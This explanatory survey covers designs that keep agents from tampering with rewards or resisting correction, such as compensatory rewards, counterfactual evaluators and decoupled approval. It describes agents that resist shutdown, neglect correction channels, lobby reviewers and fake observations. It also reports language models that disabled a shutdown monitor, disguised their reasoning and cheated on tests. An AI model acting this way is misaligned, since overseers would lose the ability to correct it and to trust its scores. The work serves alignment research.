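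Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives a general formula. If the designer switches an agent from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁, the agent should receive a one-off payment of

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of its expected future reward.

Suppose the agent has two jobs left. The current reviewer would give 8 points for each careful job, so V(R₀ | π₀) = 16. The designer wants to switch to a reviewer who would give 5, so V(R₁ | π₁) = 10. Without compensation, the agent would sacrifice up to 6 points to keep the current reviewer. With a compensating reward of 16 − 10 = 6, it expects 16 points either way. If the new reviewer instead gave 9 points a job, the compensating reward would be 16 − 18 = −2, so the agent wouldn't gain by causing that switch either. The compensating reward is fixed at the switch, so afterwards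 the agent does its best by the new reviewer's standard.

The same reward adjustment can stop an agent from influencing a fact that its later reward depends on. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door of a concert. It later works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are under age, and the robot misjudges whether a visitor is an adult a third of the time. Staff check one visitor in a hundred, correct any mistake and take a point from the robot for it. The robot earns about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

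A compensating payment at the move from door to bar cancels the robot's expected profit from drinks, so only the penalties at the door affect its choice there. They average 1/300 of a point per visitor if the robot judges by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. At the bar, it still serves only people with wristbands.

The reward for shutting down has to match what the agent would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version of this rule, in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from that point on. The agent can still gain by taking a route on which nobody can press the shutdown button.

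### An indifferent agent neglects the correction channel

Compensation makes the agent indifferent to correction but gives it no reason to help. Suppose the designer can replace the reviewer only through a channel that the agent has to maintain, and the agent loses 0.1 points by maintaining it. The compensated agent then expects 15.9 points if it maintains the channel, whether or not the replacement happens, and 16 if it lets the channel fail, so it lets the channel fail.

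In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. Given two actions, the agent prefers the one that is better if nobody presses the button, however small the advantage and however bad the result if someone does press it. In their example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

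The payment itself causes this neglect, because the worse the agent would do after correction, the smaller V(R₁ | π₁) is and the larger the payment. The LessWrong wiki article *Utility indifference* considers one version of the scheme flawed because its formula includes the new goal with a minus sign.

Soares and colleagues found a second fault, which can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent's reward for being shut down equals the reward it would expect if nobody pressed the button. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the shutdown reward is 10. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.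 An agent with a reviewer might similarly arrange for the designer to replace the reviewer whenever a job went badly, and be rewarded as if the job had gone well.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a partial repair called causal indifference. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone outside its influence had set the instruction. It then has reason to prepare for every instruction, including shutdown, and to avoid building helpers that would ignore an instruction. But it has no reason to make sure the person giving the instruction is well informed. None of the algorithms they reviewed met all of Soares and colleagues' conditions.

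The compensation also cancels only the gain or loss from the change of standard itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations of a car-making agent that could press or disable its own shutdown button. If either action happened to raise car production, the agent had a reason to take it despite the compensation. The designer must therefore ensure that interfering with the button leaves the agent worse off. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that an agent would also lose nothing by deleting the compensation rule. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent gains a little by keeping the rule.

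### Letting the agent refuse, then rewarding it for accepting

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead has the designer first give the agent a way to refuse any correction without penalty. Lobbying against a correction is then wasted effort, because the agent can simply refuse it. The designer next rewards each choice by the value it would have had if the agent had refused the correction, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts.

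In the two-job example, suppose the stricter reviewer will certainly arrive unless the agent refuses or lobbies, and that lobbying costs 2 points and always works. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse the new reviewer | 16 | 16 |
| Work and accept the new reviewer | 10 | 16.1 |
| Lobby and refuse | 14 | 14 |
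| Lobby and accept | 14 | 14.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent would refuse, or lobby if it couldn't refuse. After the transformation, its best choice is to work and accept. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and cares only about the reward for the present choice, so it has no reason to protect its ability to earn rewards later. As with the car-making agent, the scheme requires that any interference with the correction channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Otherwise, the agent could be indifferent between blocking corrections and leaving the channel alone.

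Hudson tested the idea on three language models, which had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they had a way to disable the monitor and the plain goal of passing the tests, they disabled it 73.4 percent of the time. When Hudson's prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they did so 1 percent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 percent. But the models still tried to cheat in 92.2 percent of cases, so the transformed goal made them accept correction without making them do the task honestly. The results also come from prompting alone, which is weaker evidence than training a model on the transformed reward would be.

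### False information under a fixed standard

Fixing the standard doesn't ensure that the scorer has accurate information. The chess-playing agent with a fixed goal won't rewrite the goal, but it may still alter the chess program to report a win. Everitt and Hutter treat this as a separate kind of tampering, in which the agent corrupts the reward function's inputs rather than the function itself.

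They model it with a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent can see only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting certain squares, it can add fake diamonds to its view, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens. To earn the highest reward, it covers its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. The standard never changes, but there is still a causal path to the reward:

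action → camera → observation → reward

When the agent and the scorer share one camera, faking what it shows has a natural limit, because the fakes also hide things the agent may need to see. The limit disappears when they have separate sources of information. For example, if a reviewer reads only the agent's written reports, the agent can mislead the reviewer without losing any information itself.

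The designer could base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. On the small board, the designer could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. A fake picture would not help the agent, but a designer who knew the right moves in advance could simply program them.

A more practical remedy is to score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed this in response to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter all its observations. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses the model to infer the state of the environment and computes its reward from that state. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can remember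 doing so, and if its model is accurate, it won't count the picture as a diamond. Hibbard demonstrated the approach with two simple examples but gave no general proof.

In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the reward changes from a function of the latest observation to R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's belief state, its internal summary of everything it has done and observed. The reward function now has to decode that summary correctly. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that a diamond is in the goal area and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reversed the order of the two numbers, the same belief would be stored as (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function would score the agent as if the diamond were probably missing.

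The choice between the two agents also matters for the agent's model of the world. A foresighted agent has an incentive to prevent changes to its model, even improvements, if they would alter how the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs. An oblivious agent has no such incentive, and Everitt and Hutter combine it with belief-based rewards to remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

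The combination works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, since its beliefs can't contain information that its history lacks. The designer must also be able to read those beliefs. For an agent that writes legal briefs, the reward would have to depend on whether the agent believes that the cases it cites are real, regardless of what it tells the reviewer. If the reward function measured that belief incorrectly, the agent could game it by entering belief states that are wrongly scored as success.

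## Reward what uninfluenced evaluators would have said

An agent judged by a fixed standard gains nothing by lobbying its evaluators, but it also can't use anything they decide later. Designers often need those later decisions, because many questions come up only after the agent starts work. To use them without rewarding lobbying, designers can base the reward on what the evaluators would have decided without the agent's influence.

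Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an event X, such as the reviewer approving a plan. The designer wants an event-dependent reward, which follows one rule, R₁, if X happens and another, R₀, if it doesn't:

I_X·R₁ + (1 − I_X)·R₀

Here I_X is 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that expects to earn more under R₁ has a reason to make X happen.

### Why the robot gives a child a wristband

In the example of the concert robot, X is "the guest has a wristband". At the bar, the robot earns a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses a point for serving a guest without one. At the door, it can give a wristband, withhold it, or ask for identification. Asking always reveals the guest's age, but the robot loses a point for bothering the guest. As before, half the guests are adults, two thirds of guests look their age, and staff check one guest in a hundred at random. If the robot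 was wrong about a guest they check, staff correct the mistake and deduct a point from the robot.

Suppose a guest looks too young to drink. The chance that the guest is an adult is then 1/3, and the robot's choices have these values:

- **Give a wristband.** With probability 2/3 × 1/100 = 2/300, staff find a minor and remove the wristband. The robot loses a point and sells no drink. Otherwise it sells a drink for a point, so it expects 298/300 − 2/300 = 296/300, or about 0.99.
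- **Withhold it.** With probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, staff find an adult and supply the wristband. The robot loses a point at the door and earns one at the bar. Otherwise it earns nothing, so it expects 0.
- **Ask for identification.** The robot pays a point for asking and earns one back a third of the time, so it expects −0.67.

The robot therefore gives a wristband to someone it believes is probably a child. Withholding it would become the better choice only if staff checked more than three quarters of the guests, because giving the wristband is worth 1 − 4c/3 when they check a share c. If staff kept checking one in a hundred, the robot would stop giving the wristband only if the penalty for a mistake exceeded 249 points, and it would then ask for identification instead.

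### Pay by what a default policy would have produced

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first repair, the policy counterfactual, replaces X with another event, Y: the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. They choose the policy of always asking for identification. Under that policy every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so Y is true exactly when the guest is an adult. After observing a history h, the robot calculates the probability of Y as

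P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, default policy)

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s, here "adult" and "minor". The robot's action at the door enters only through h. It can change what the robot knows about the guest's age, but it can't change the age.

If p is the probability that the guest is an adult, serving a drink is now worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For the young-looking guest this is about −1/3, with or without a wristband, so the robot won't serve the guest unless it learns more. Giving the guest a wristband no longer increases the reward at the bar but still carries an expected penalty of 2/300, so the robot doesn't give one.

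The robot never has to carry out the default policy. It would lose a point per guest if it always asked for identification, but it loses no points by predicting the result. The designer needs a default policy whose results are trustworthy and a model good enough to predict them.

Staff lose live control over the robot under this reward, because it treats their actual decisions only as evidence about the guest's age. Suppose staff also began to remove wristbands from one adult in twenty for being drunk, and the robot modelled these removals as random. A guest whom the robot knew to be an adult would have kept the wristband under the default policy with probability 0.95. Serving that guest would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points even after staff had taken the wristband away, so staff could no longer stop the robot from serving someone by removing a wristband.

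### Pay only on the cases that a random check settles

The second repair, the causal counterfactual, keeps that control. It uses two events that the robot can't affect: staff check the guest and find an adult, or they check and find a minor. Serving a drink earns a point in the first case, loses a point in the second, and earns nothing if staff never checked the guest.

There is a 1/300 chance that the young-looking guest is an adult whom staff will check. Staff give such a guest a wristband if the robot didn't, so the guest reaches the bar with one whatever the robot does at the door. The robot's expected reward at the bar is therefore 1/300 for every choice, and the choices differ only in how much reward the robot loses at the door.

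| Choice for a young-looking guest | Original reward | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for identification | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.997 |

At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether staff have checked a guest. If the guest has a wristband, staff can't have found that the guest is a minor, since they would have removed it. Serving can then earn a point but can't lose one. Without a wristband the reverse holds, so the robot serves guests according to whether they actually have a wristband.

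This works only while the robot can't rule out that a guest was checked. If staff stamped the hands of everyone they checked, the robot would know that serving an unstamped guest could neither earn nor lose a point, and it would have no reason to go by the wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the agent always consider it possible that at least one of the two events happened. The agent must also be unable to influence the probability of either event.

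The bar reward is also very small on average. When a guest who looks old enough arrives with a wristband, the chance that staff have checked them is only 2/299, so serving them a drink earns the robot about 0.007 points on average. If the robot lost 0.01 points for pouring a drink, it would serve only the rare guests who got their wristbands from staff, because it can tell from its penalty at the door that staff checked them. The designer could multiply the bar reward by a hundred, but it would then be rarer and more erratic than the other rewards the robot learns from.

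A variant gives the robot all its reward, including the penalties at the door, only for guests whom staff check. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't affect an event's probability and gets the same reward whenever the event happens, it behaves as if the event were impossible. Here the event is "no check", so the robot behaves as if staff checked everyone. With c = 1 in the formula above, giving the young-looking guest a wristband is worth 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

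### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to the whole process of learning a standard from evaluators. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is the easier goal to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1.

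A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not choose. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The process can have either property, or neither, depending on what the parents would say:

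- **The parents always agree.** The child doesn't know their answer but gets the same one from either parent. The process is uninfluenceable.
- **Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss.** The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent settles the career. No single fact about that world makes one career the right one, so the process is influenceable.
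- **The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child picks its own goal by picking a parent, and the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still let the agent manipulate its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays white in a chess game if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The probability that the reward favours white is one half with or without the reversal, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

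A stricter condition rules this out. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, required that, given any particular fact, the agent's actions leave its expected goal unchanged. If the coin lands heads, the reversal changes the chess agent's goal from a white win to a black win, which breaks the condition. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met the condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

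Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history, so the two have the same optimal policies. However, the matching process may learn goals that nobody intended. Let B and D be the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. In the coin-toss case, their matching process assigns the child the goal (3/2)B − (1/2)D if both parents would say "banker", and (1/2)B + (1/2)D if they would disagree. These goals average to B when the child has heard "banker" from one parent, as they should. But the first goal subtracts points for success as a doctor, although neither parent asked for that.

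### What a riggable process can cost

Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and the child loses a point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that gives it 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father gives it 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by either goal, because the child would get 10 instead of 9 for becoming a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for becoming a doctor.

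Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. An optimal agent never does it when the process is unriggable. They prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled, by a map that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal agent does do it. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because of the rewards the designer happened to attach to it.

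They fix such processes with a counterfactual, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own message, but that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

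They tested the repair in a small gridworld. The agent starts one step from some money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step from a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step away and the mother two, and every step costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, and gives each goal half weight if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is the one she would name.

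| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its value by its own reckoning | Its value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
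| Unknown, but always the same | Visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear her answer before the answer counts, so it wastes four steps. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", and it avoids them because half the banker reward is worth more to it than the full doctor reward. An agent that learned its standard from reviewers might likewise avoid the reviewer whose answer it expected to make its work harder.

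The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row, but partly because the researchers took the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the agent would have been just as immune to manipulation, and as sure of the father's answer as this one is of the mother's.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that making a learning process unriggable conflicts with letting people correct it. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". To avoid this conflict, Everitt and Hutter propose making the agent oblivious to changes in its learning process. The agent would then plan for what it may learn from its evaluators but would have no reason to resist having the process replaced. If the learning went wrong,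 the designer could swap in a process that always returned the current standard.

### Learn the intended standard directly

A designer can also make learning uninfluenceable without a default policy. In what Everitt and Hutter call direct learning, the agent treats the intended standard as a fixed but unknown fact and the evaluators' statements only as evidence about it, so nothing the agent does to an evaluator changes the standard.

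Suppose a law firm wants its briefs either long or short, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. A brief of the right length is worth 10 and one of the wrong length 0. A neutral reviewer names the right length 90 percent of the time, while a lobbied reviewer names whatever the agent suggests. If a neutral reviewer says "long", Bayes' rule gives

P(long | "long") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

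so the agent writes a long brief and expects 9 points. If the agent has lobbied the reviewer to say "long", the answer would have been "long" under either standard. The probability stays at 0.5 and the agent expects 5 points. Lobbying costs it 4 points because it destroys evidence.

This result depends on the agent knowing how lobbying affects reviewers. Suppose its model instead treats every answer as 90 percent reliable. The agent then has no reason to lobby on purpose, because in its model lobbying can't change the answer. But if it swayed a reviewer with a careless remark, the agent would become 90 percent sure of a standard it had suggested itself. It would be just as bad for the model to treat reviewers as right only half the time, because the agent would then stay 50 percent sure whatever they told it, and so ignore legitimate corrections.

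More experience won't fix the model, because the agent never observes the intended standard and so has nothing to compare the evaluators' answers with. The designer has to specify how evaluators err. A common choice is to assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but Everitt and Hutter point out that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, since a manipulated person need not act rationally. The policy counterfactual avoids having to specify how evaluators err. The agent can observe how they form and revise their standards, and it needs only to predict what they would say, without knowing whether they would be right.

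Data from unmanipulated people may not determine the standard either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies systems that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It finds that, for a wide range of models of how people behave, the data fit too many reward functions to guarantee good results if the environment or the discount factor (which sets the weight given to later steps) changes even slightly after training.

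To see why, take two reward functions that are identical except that the second adds 90 points when the agent enters a certain room and subtracts 100 when it leaves a step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the visit changes the total by 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so someone with either reward function behaves the same way. At 0.91, it changes the total by −1, or by −1,000 if both point values are a thousand times larger. The designer could exclude such pairs by restricting the set of allowed reward functions, but this helps only if the set contains the true one.

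Direct learning also gives the agent a new reason to influence its evaluators. Everitt and Hutter show that, under assumptions like those for a fixed standard, the agent's only instrumental goal for the evaluators' data is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, because it leads the agent to seek out people who can correct it. But the agent could also get more information by forcibly interrogating its reviewers, and the scheme does not penalize that. The policy counterfactual has the same weakness.

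### Hold a delicate variable at its default value

All these methods try to establish what the evaluators want. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar counterfactual for a delicate part of the world, such as a reviewer's mood, about which the designer may have no view at all. Their path-specific objective gives the agent credit for an action's effects on the reward except those that run through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, the agent maximises the expected value of

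U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

where U is the total reward and Z_a is the value that Z takes after action a. In the lobbying example, the agent gets the reward for the work it actually did, from a reviewer in the mood that the default action would have left. This is 8 for careful work and 5 for rushing and lobbying.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path and arrive late, for a reward of 1. A short path would give a reward of 10, but someone is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short path.

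An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path. The designer could add a penalty for barging, but would have to think of it first. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. By that calculation, the short path is still blocked after barging, so the agent takes the long one.

The agent still takes the person's position into account. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from the new position and the agent takes the short path. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues made 10 percent of the agent's actions random, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage of the clear path. They scored the agents with a reward that none of the agents had seen, which subtracted 11 for barging. The ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent got 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions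 averaged 0.9.

The designer must supply the default value, and Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to get one. The best is to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a trusted default policy, as the policy counterfactual does. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value, as an agent with a fixed standard does with its standard. Scoring separately drawn actions also fits the framework. The default value must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

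Calculating the reward is harder when the agent acts over several steps. A brief's quality should affect the reward, but the brief may also change the reviewer's mood, which affects later scores. The designer needs the score the reviewer would give this brief if they were in the mood a different brief would have left them in. No experiment can produce that score directly, because the reviewer would need to have read this brief and also to have read only the other one. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for this reason, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. A simulation can identify these effects if it models the reviewer correctly.

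### When the default or the model is wrong

A poor default policy can make a counterfactual reward encourage bad behavior, even if the agent has no incentive to manipulate the evaluators. Suppose the designer of the concert robot chose "give everyone a wristband" as the default. A minor would then keep the wristband unless staff checked, so serving a known minor would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 points, and the robot would sell drinks to minors.

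A less obvious fault of a default under which the agent does very little is that it can exclude real changes in reviewers' standards. Reviewers often raise their standards because of something they have seen the agent do. Suppose a reviewer discovers invented citations in the agent's briefs and starts to check every reference. If the agent had written nothing, the reviewer would not have seen those citations or started checking, so the agent would still be rewarded by the old standard. Everitt and Hutter warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update for this reason.

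Errors in the causal model can restore the incentive to influence evaluators. In the lobbying example, the designer might estimate the uninfluenced score by subtracting the predicted effect of lobbying from the reported score of 11. Lobbying actually adds 6 points. If the model estimates 4, rushing and lobbying earns a reward of 7, and careful work is still better. If the model estimates 2, rushing and lobbying earns 9, and the agent lobbies. The designer can tolerate some error only because rushing lowers quality by 3 points. If the agent could lobby and still work carefully, any underestimate would reward lobbying.

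### Evaluators whom someone has already influenced

A counterfactual removes only the influence the agent would add after the starting point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob would rate being shown them at −100 each time. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100. Showing them for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them is rewarded for converting him.

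Judging every step by Bob's initial standard removes this incentive if Bob starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule rewards the system for showing him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would return to his natural state if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if an agent had lobbied its reviewer for months before the designer adopted a counterfactual reward, that reward would lock in the standard the lobbying had produced.

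The designer might use an earlier starting point, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right. If the system had instead encouraged Bob to take up exercise, which he hated until he was used to it, the numbers would be the same, but many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count when preferences change. Every rule either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that it prevented the system from doing anything in many settings.

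### Influence that earns nothing can still happen

An agent with no incentive to change its evaluators may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as an ordinary part of the world.

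All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because they kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They say a designer can disprove stability with one bad example but will find it hard to prove.

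A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a case where removing the incentive does help. A system chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the later ones. Five panda posts therefore bring 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that counts clicks shows pandas. If the system instead calculates clicks from the user's original opinions, the average for five panda posts is only about 0.66, so it shows cats and leaves the user's opinions unchanged.

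But the system can choose only among the posts it has. If all of them change the user's opinions, those opinions will change whichever way the system calculates its reward.

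## Have evaluators score separately drawn actions, and shorten the agent's planning

To calculate an uninfluenced score, the designer needs a model that predicts what the reviewer would have said. Decoupled approval avoids the need for this model by having the agent take one action and the reviewer score another, which the agent drew separately. If the action the agent took sways the reviewer, the benefit goes to the action being scored, which may well be careful work.

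*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds the method from two parts. The first is approval, a score that an evaluator gives a proposed action after considering its expected later consequences. The agent can therefore favour the action with the highest approval at each step and ignore all later scores, which makes its optimisation myopic. The second is decoupling, which means the agent learns only from scores of actions it drew independently of the ones it took.

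They compare decoupling with a slower procedure, in which the agent describes each action to a reviewer and waits for the score before acting. An action can't corrupt its own score because the score is given before the action is taken. Decoupling has a similar effect but lets the reviewer give scores later, when the agent may already have tried to influence the reviewer.

### One action to take, another to score

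Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. The agent draws an action a from its policy π. It then draws a second action k, the query, with the same probabilities but independently of a.
3. The agent carries out a, which leads to a new state s′. If a involved lobbying, the reviewer is no longer neutral in s′.
4. The reviewer scores k as something to do in state s.
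5. The learning algorithm adjusts the probability of k according to this score. The score isn't credited to a.

The formal setting is a corrupt-feedback decision process, the model that Kumar and colleagues introduced with REALab. The reviewer's honest answer to query k in state s is δ(s, k), but the agent observes a version that may depend on the new state s′ and on the query. For their proofs, Uesato and colleagues assume a simple kind of corruption:

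observed score = δ(s, k) + b(s′)

The offset b(s′) depends on the state the agent has brought about, but it is the same for every query.

In the lobbying example, the offset is 6 after lobbying and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent draws each of its two actions half the time:

| Action the agent takes | Score if the query is careful work | Score if the query is rushing and lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 8 | 5 |
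| Rushing and lobbying | 14 | 11 |
| Average | 11 | 8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only two of these four scores, the 8 for care after the agent takes care and the 11 for rushing after it lobbies, so it favours lobbying. A decoupled agent learns from all four. Lobbying raises the average scores for care and rushing by 3 each, so care leads by 11 to 8, the same gap as in the true scores.

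### Why an equal offset drops out

The result holds for any number of actions and any probabilities. In a policy-gradient method, the policy has adjustable parameters θ, and each score changes them by

α × (observed score) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is a small step size and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that raises the probability of k fastest. Leaving out α, the average change is

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

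The last term is a product of two averages because b(s′) depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all queries always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

Only the first term remains, and it is the average change that honest scores would have produced. If the reviewer had scored the action taken, the offset and the direction would both have depended on that action, so we couldn't have split the average this way.

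Let q be the probability that the agent works carefully, controlled by one parameter through a logistic curve. The average change in that parameter is q(1 − q) times the amount by which careful work outscores rushing on average. At q = ½, honest scores give ¼ × (8 − 5) = 0.75 and decoupled scores give ¼ × (11 − 8) = 0.75. Ordinary learning gives ¼ × (8 − 11) = −0.75, which pushes the agent towards lobbying. If the agent lobbies nine times out of ten, lobbying adds 5.4 to both average decoupled scores, so careful work still leads by 3.

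The proof shows that, on average, training pushes a neural network in the same direction as honest scores would. It doesn't guarantee that the network will reach the best policy, and single updates become noisier because the offset changes from one round to the next. Uesato and colleagues proved a stronger result for a Q-learning version that weights each update by the inverse of the query's probability. With finitely many states and actions, the learned difference in value between two actions converges to the true difference in approval.

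They also generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80 percent of the true reward that the evaluator's own policy earned. The decoupled agent succeeded in every world, while an agent that learned from approval of its own actions succeeded in 35 percent.

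### When lobbying favours one kind of work

The proof fails if influence raises some queries' scores more than others. A lobbied reviewer might become lenient about rushed work without thinking any better of careful work. Let p be the probability that the agent rushes and lobbies. The average scores then depend on what lobbying does to the reviewer:

| What a lobbied reviewer does | Average for careful work | Average for rushed work | When care leads |
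|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 to every score | 8 + 6p | 5 + 6p | Always |
| Gives everything a 10 | 8 + 2p | 5 + 5p | Unless p = 1 |
| Adds 6 to rushed work only | 8 | 5 + 6p | If p is below 1/2 |
| Adds 30 to rushed work only | 8 | 5 + 30p | If p is below 1/10 |

In the third row, the result depends on how often the agent lobbies at the start. If it lobbies 40 percent of the time, rushed work averages 7.4, so training makes lobbying rarer, which lowers the average for rushed work further. If it lobbies 60 percent of the time, rushed work averages 8.6 and training makes lobbying more common. Decoupling still improves on ordinary learning, under which rushed work earns 11 against 8 however rare lobbying is. But decoupling may give no protection if the agent already lobbies often at the start or if the lobbying is very effective.

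Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and say the assumption of an equal offset is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method still works if the agent rarely chooses these actions, as in the example, but leave a general proof to later work. The assumption probably often fails for human reviewers, since an agent that persuades a reviewer that references don't matter raises only the scores of briefs with bad references.

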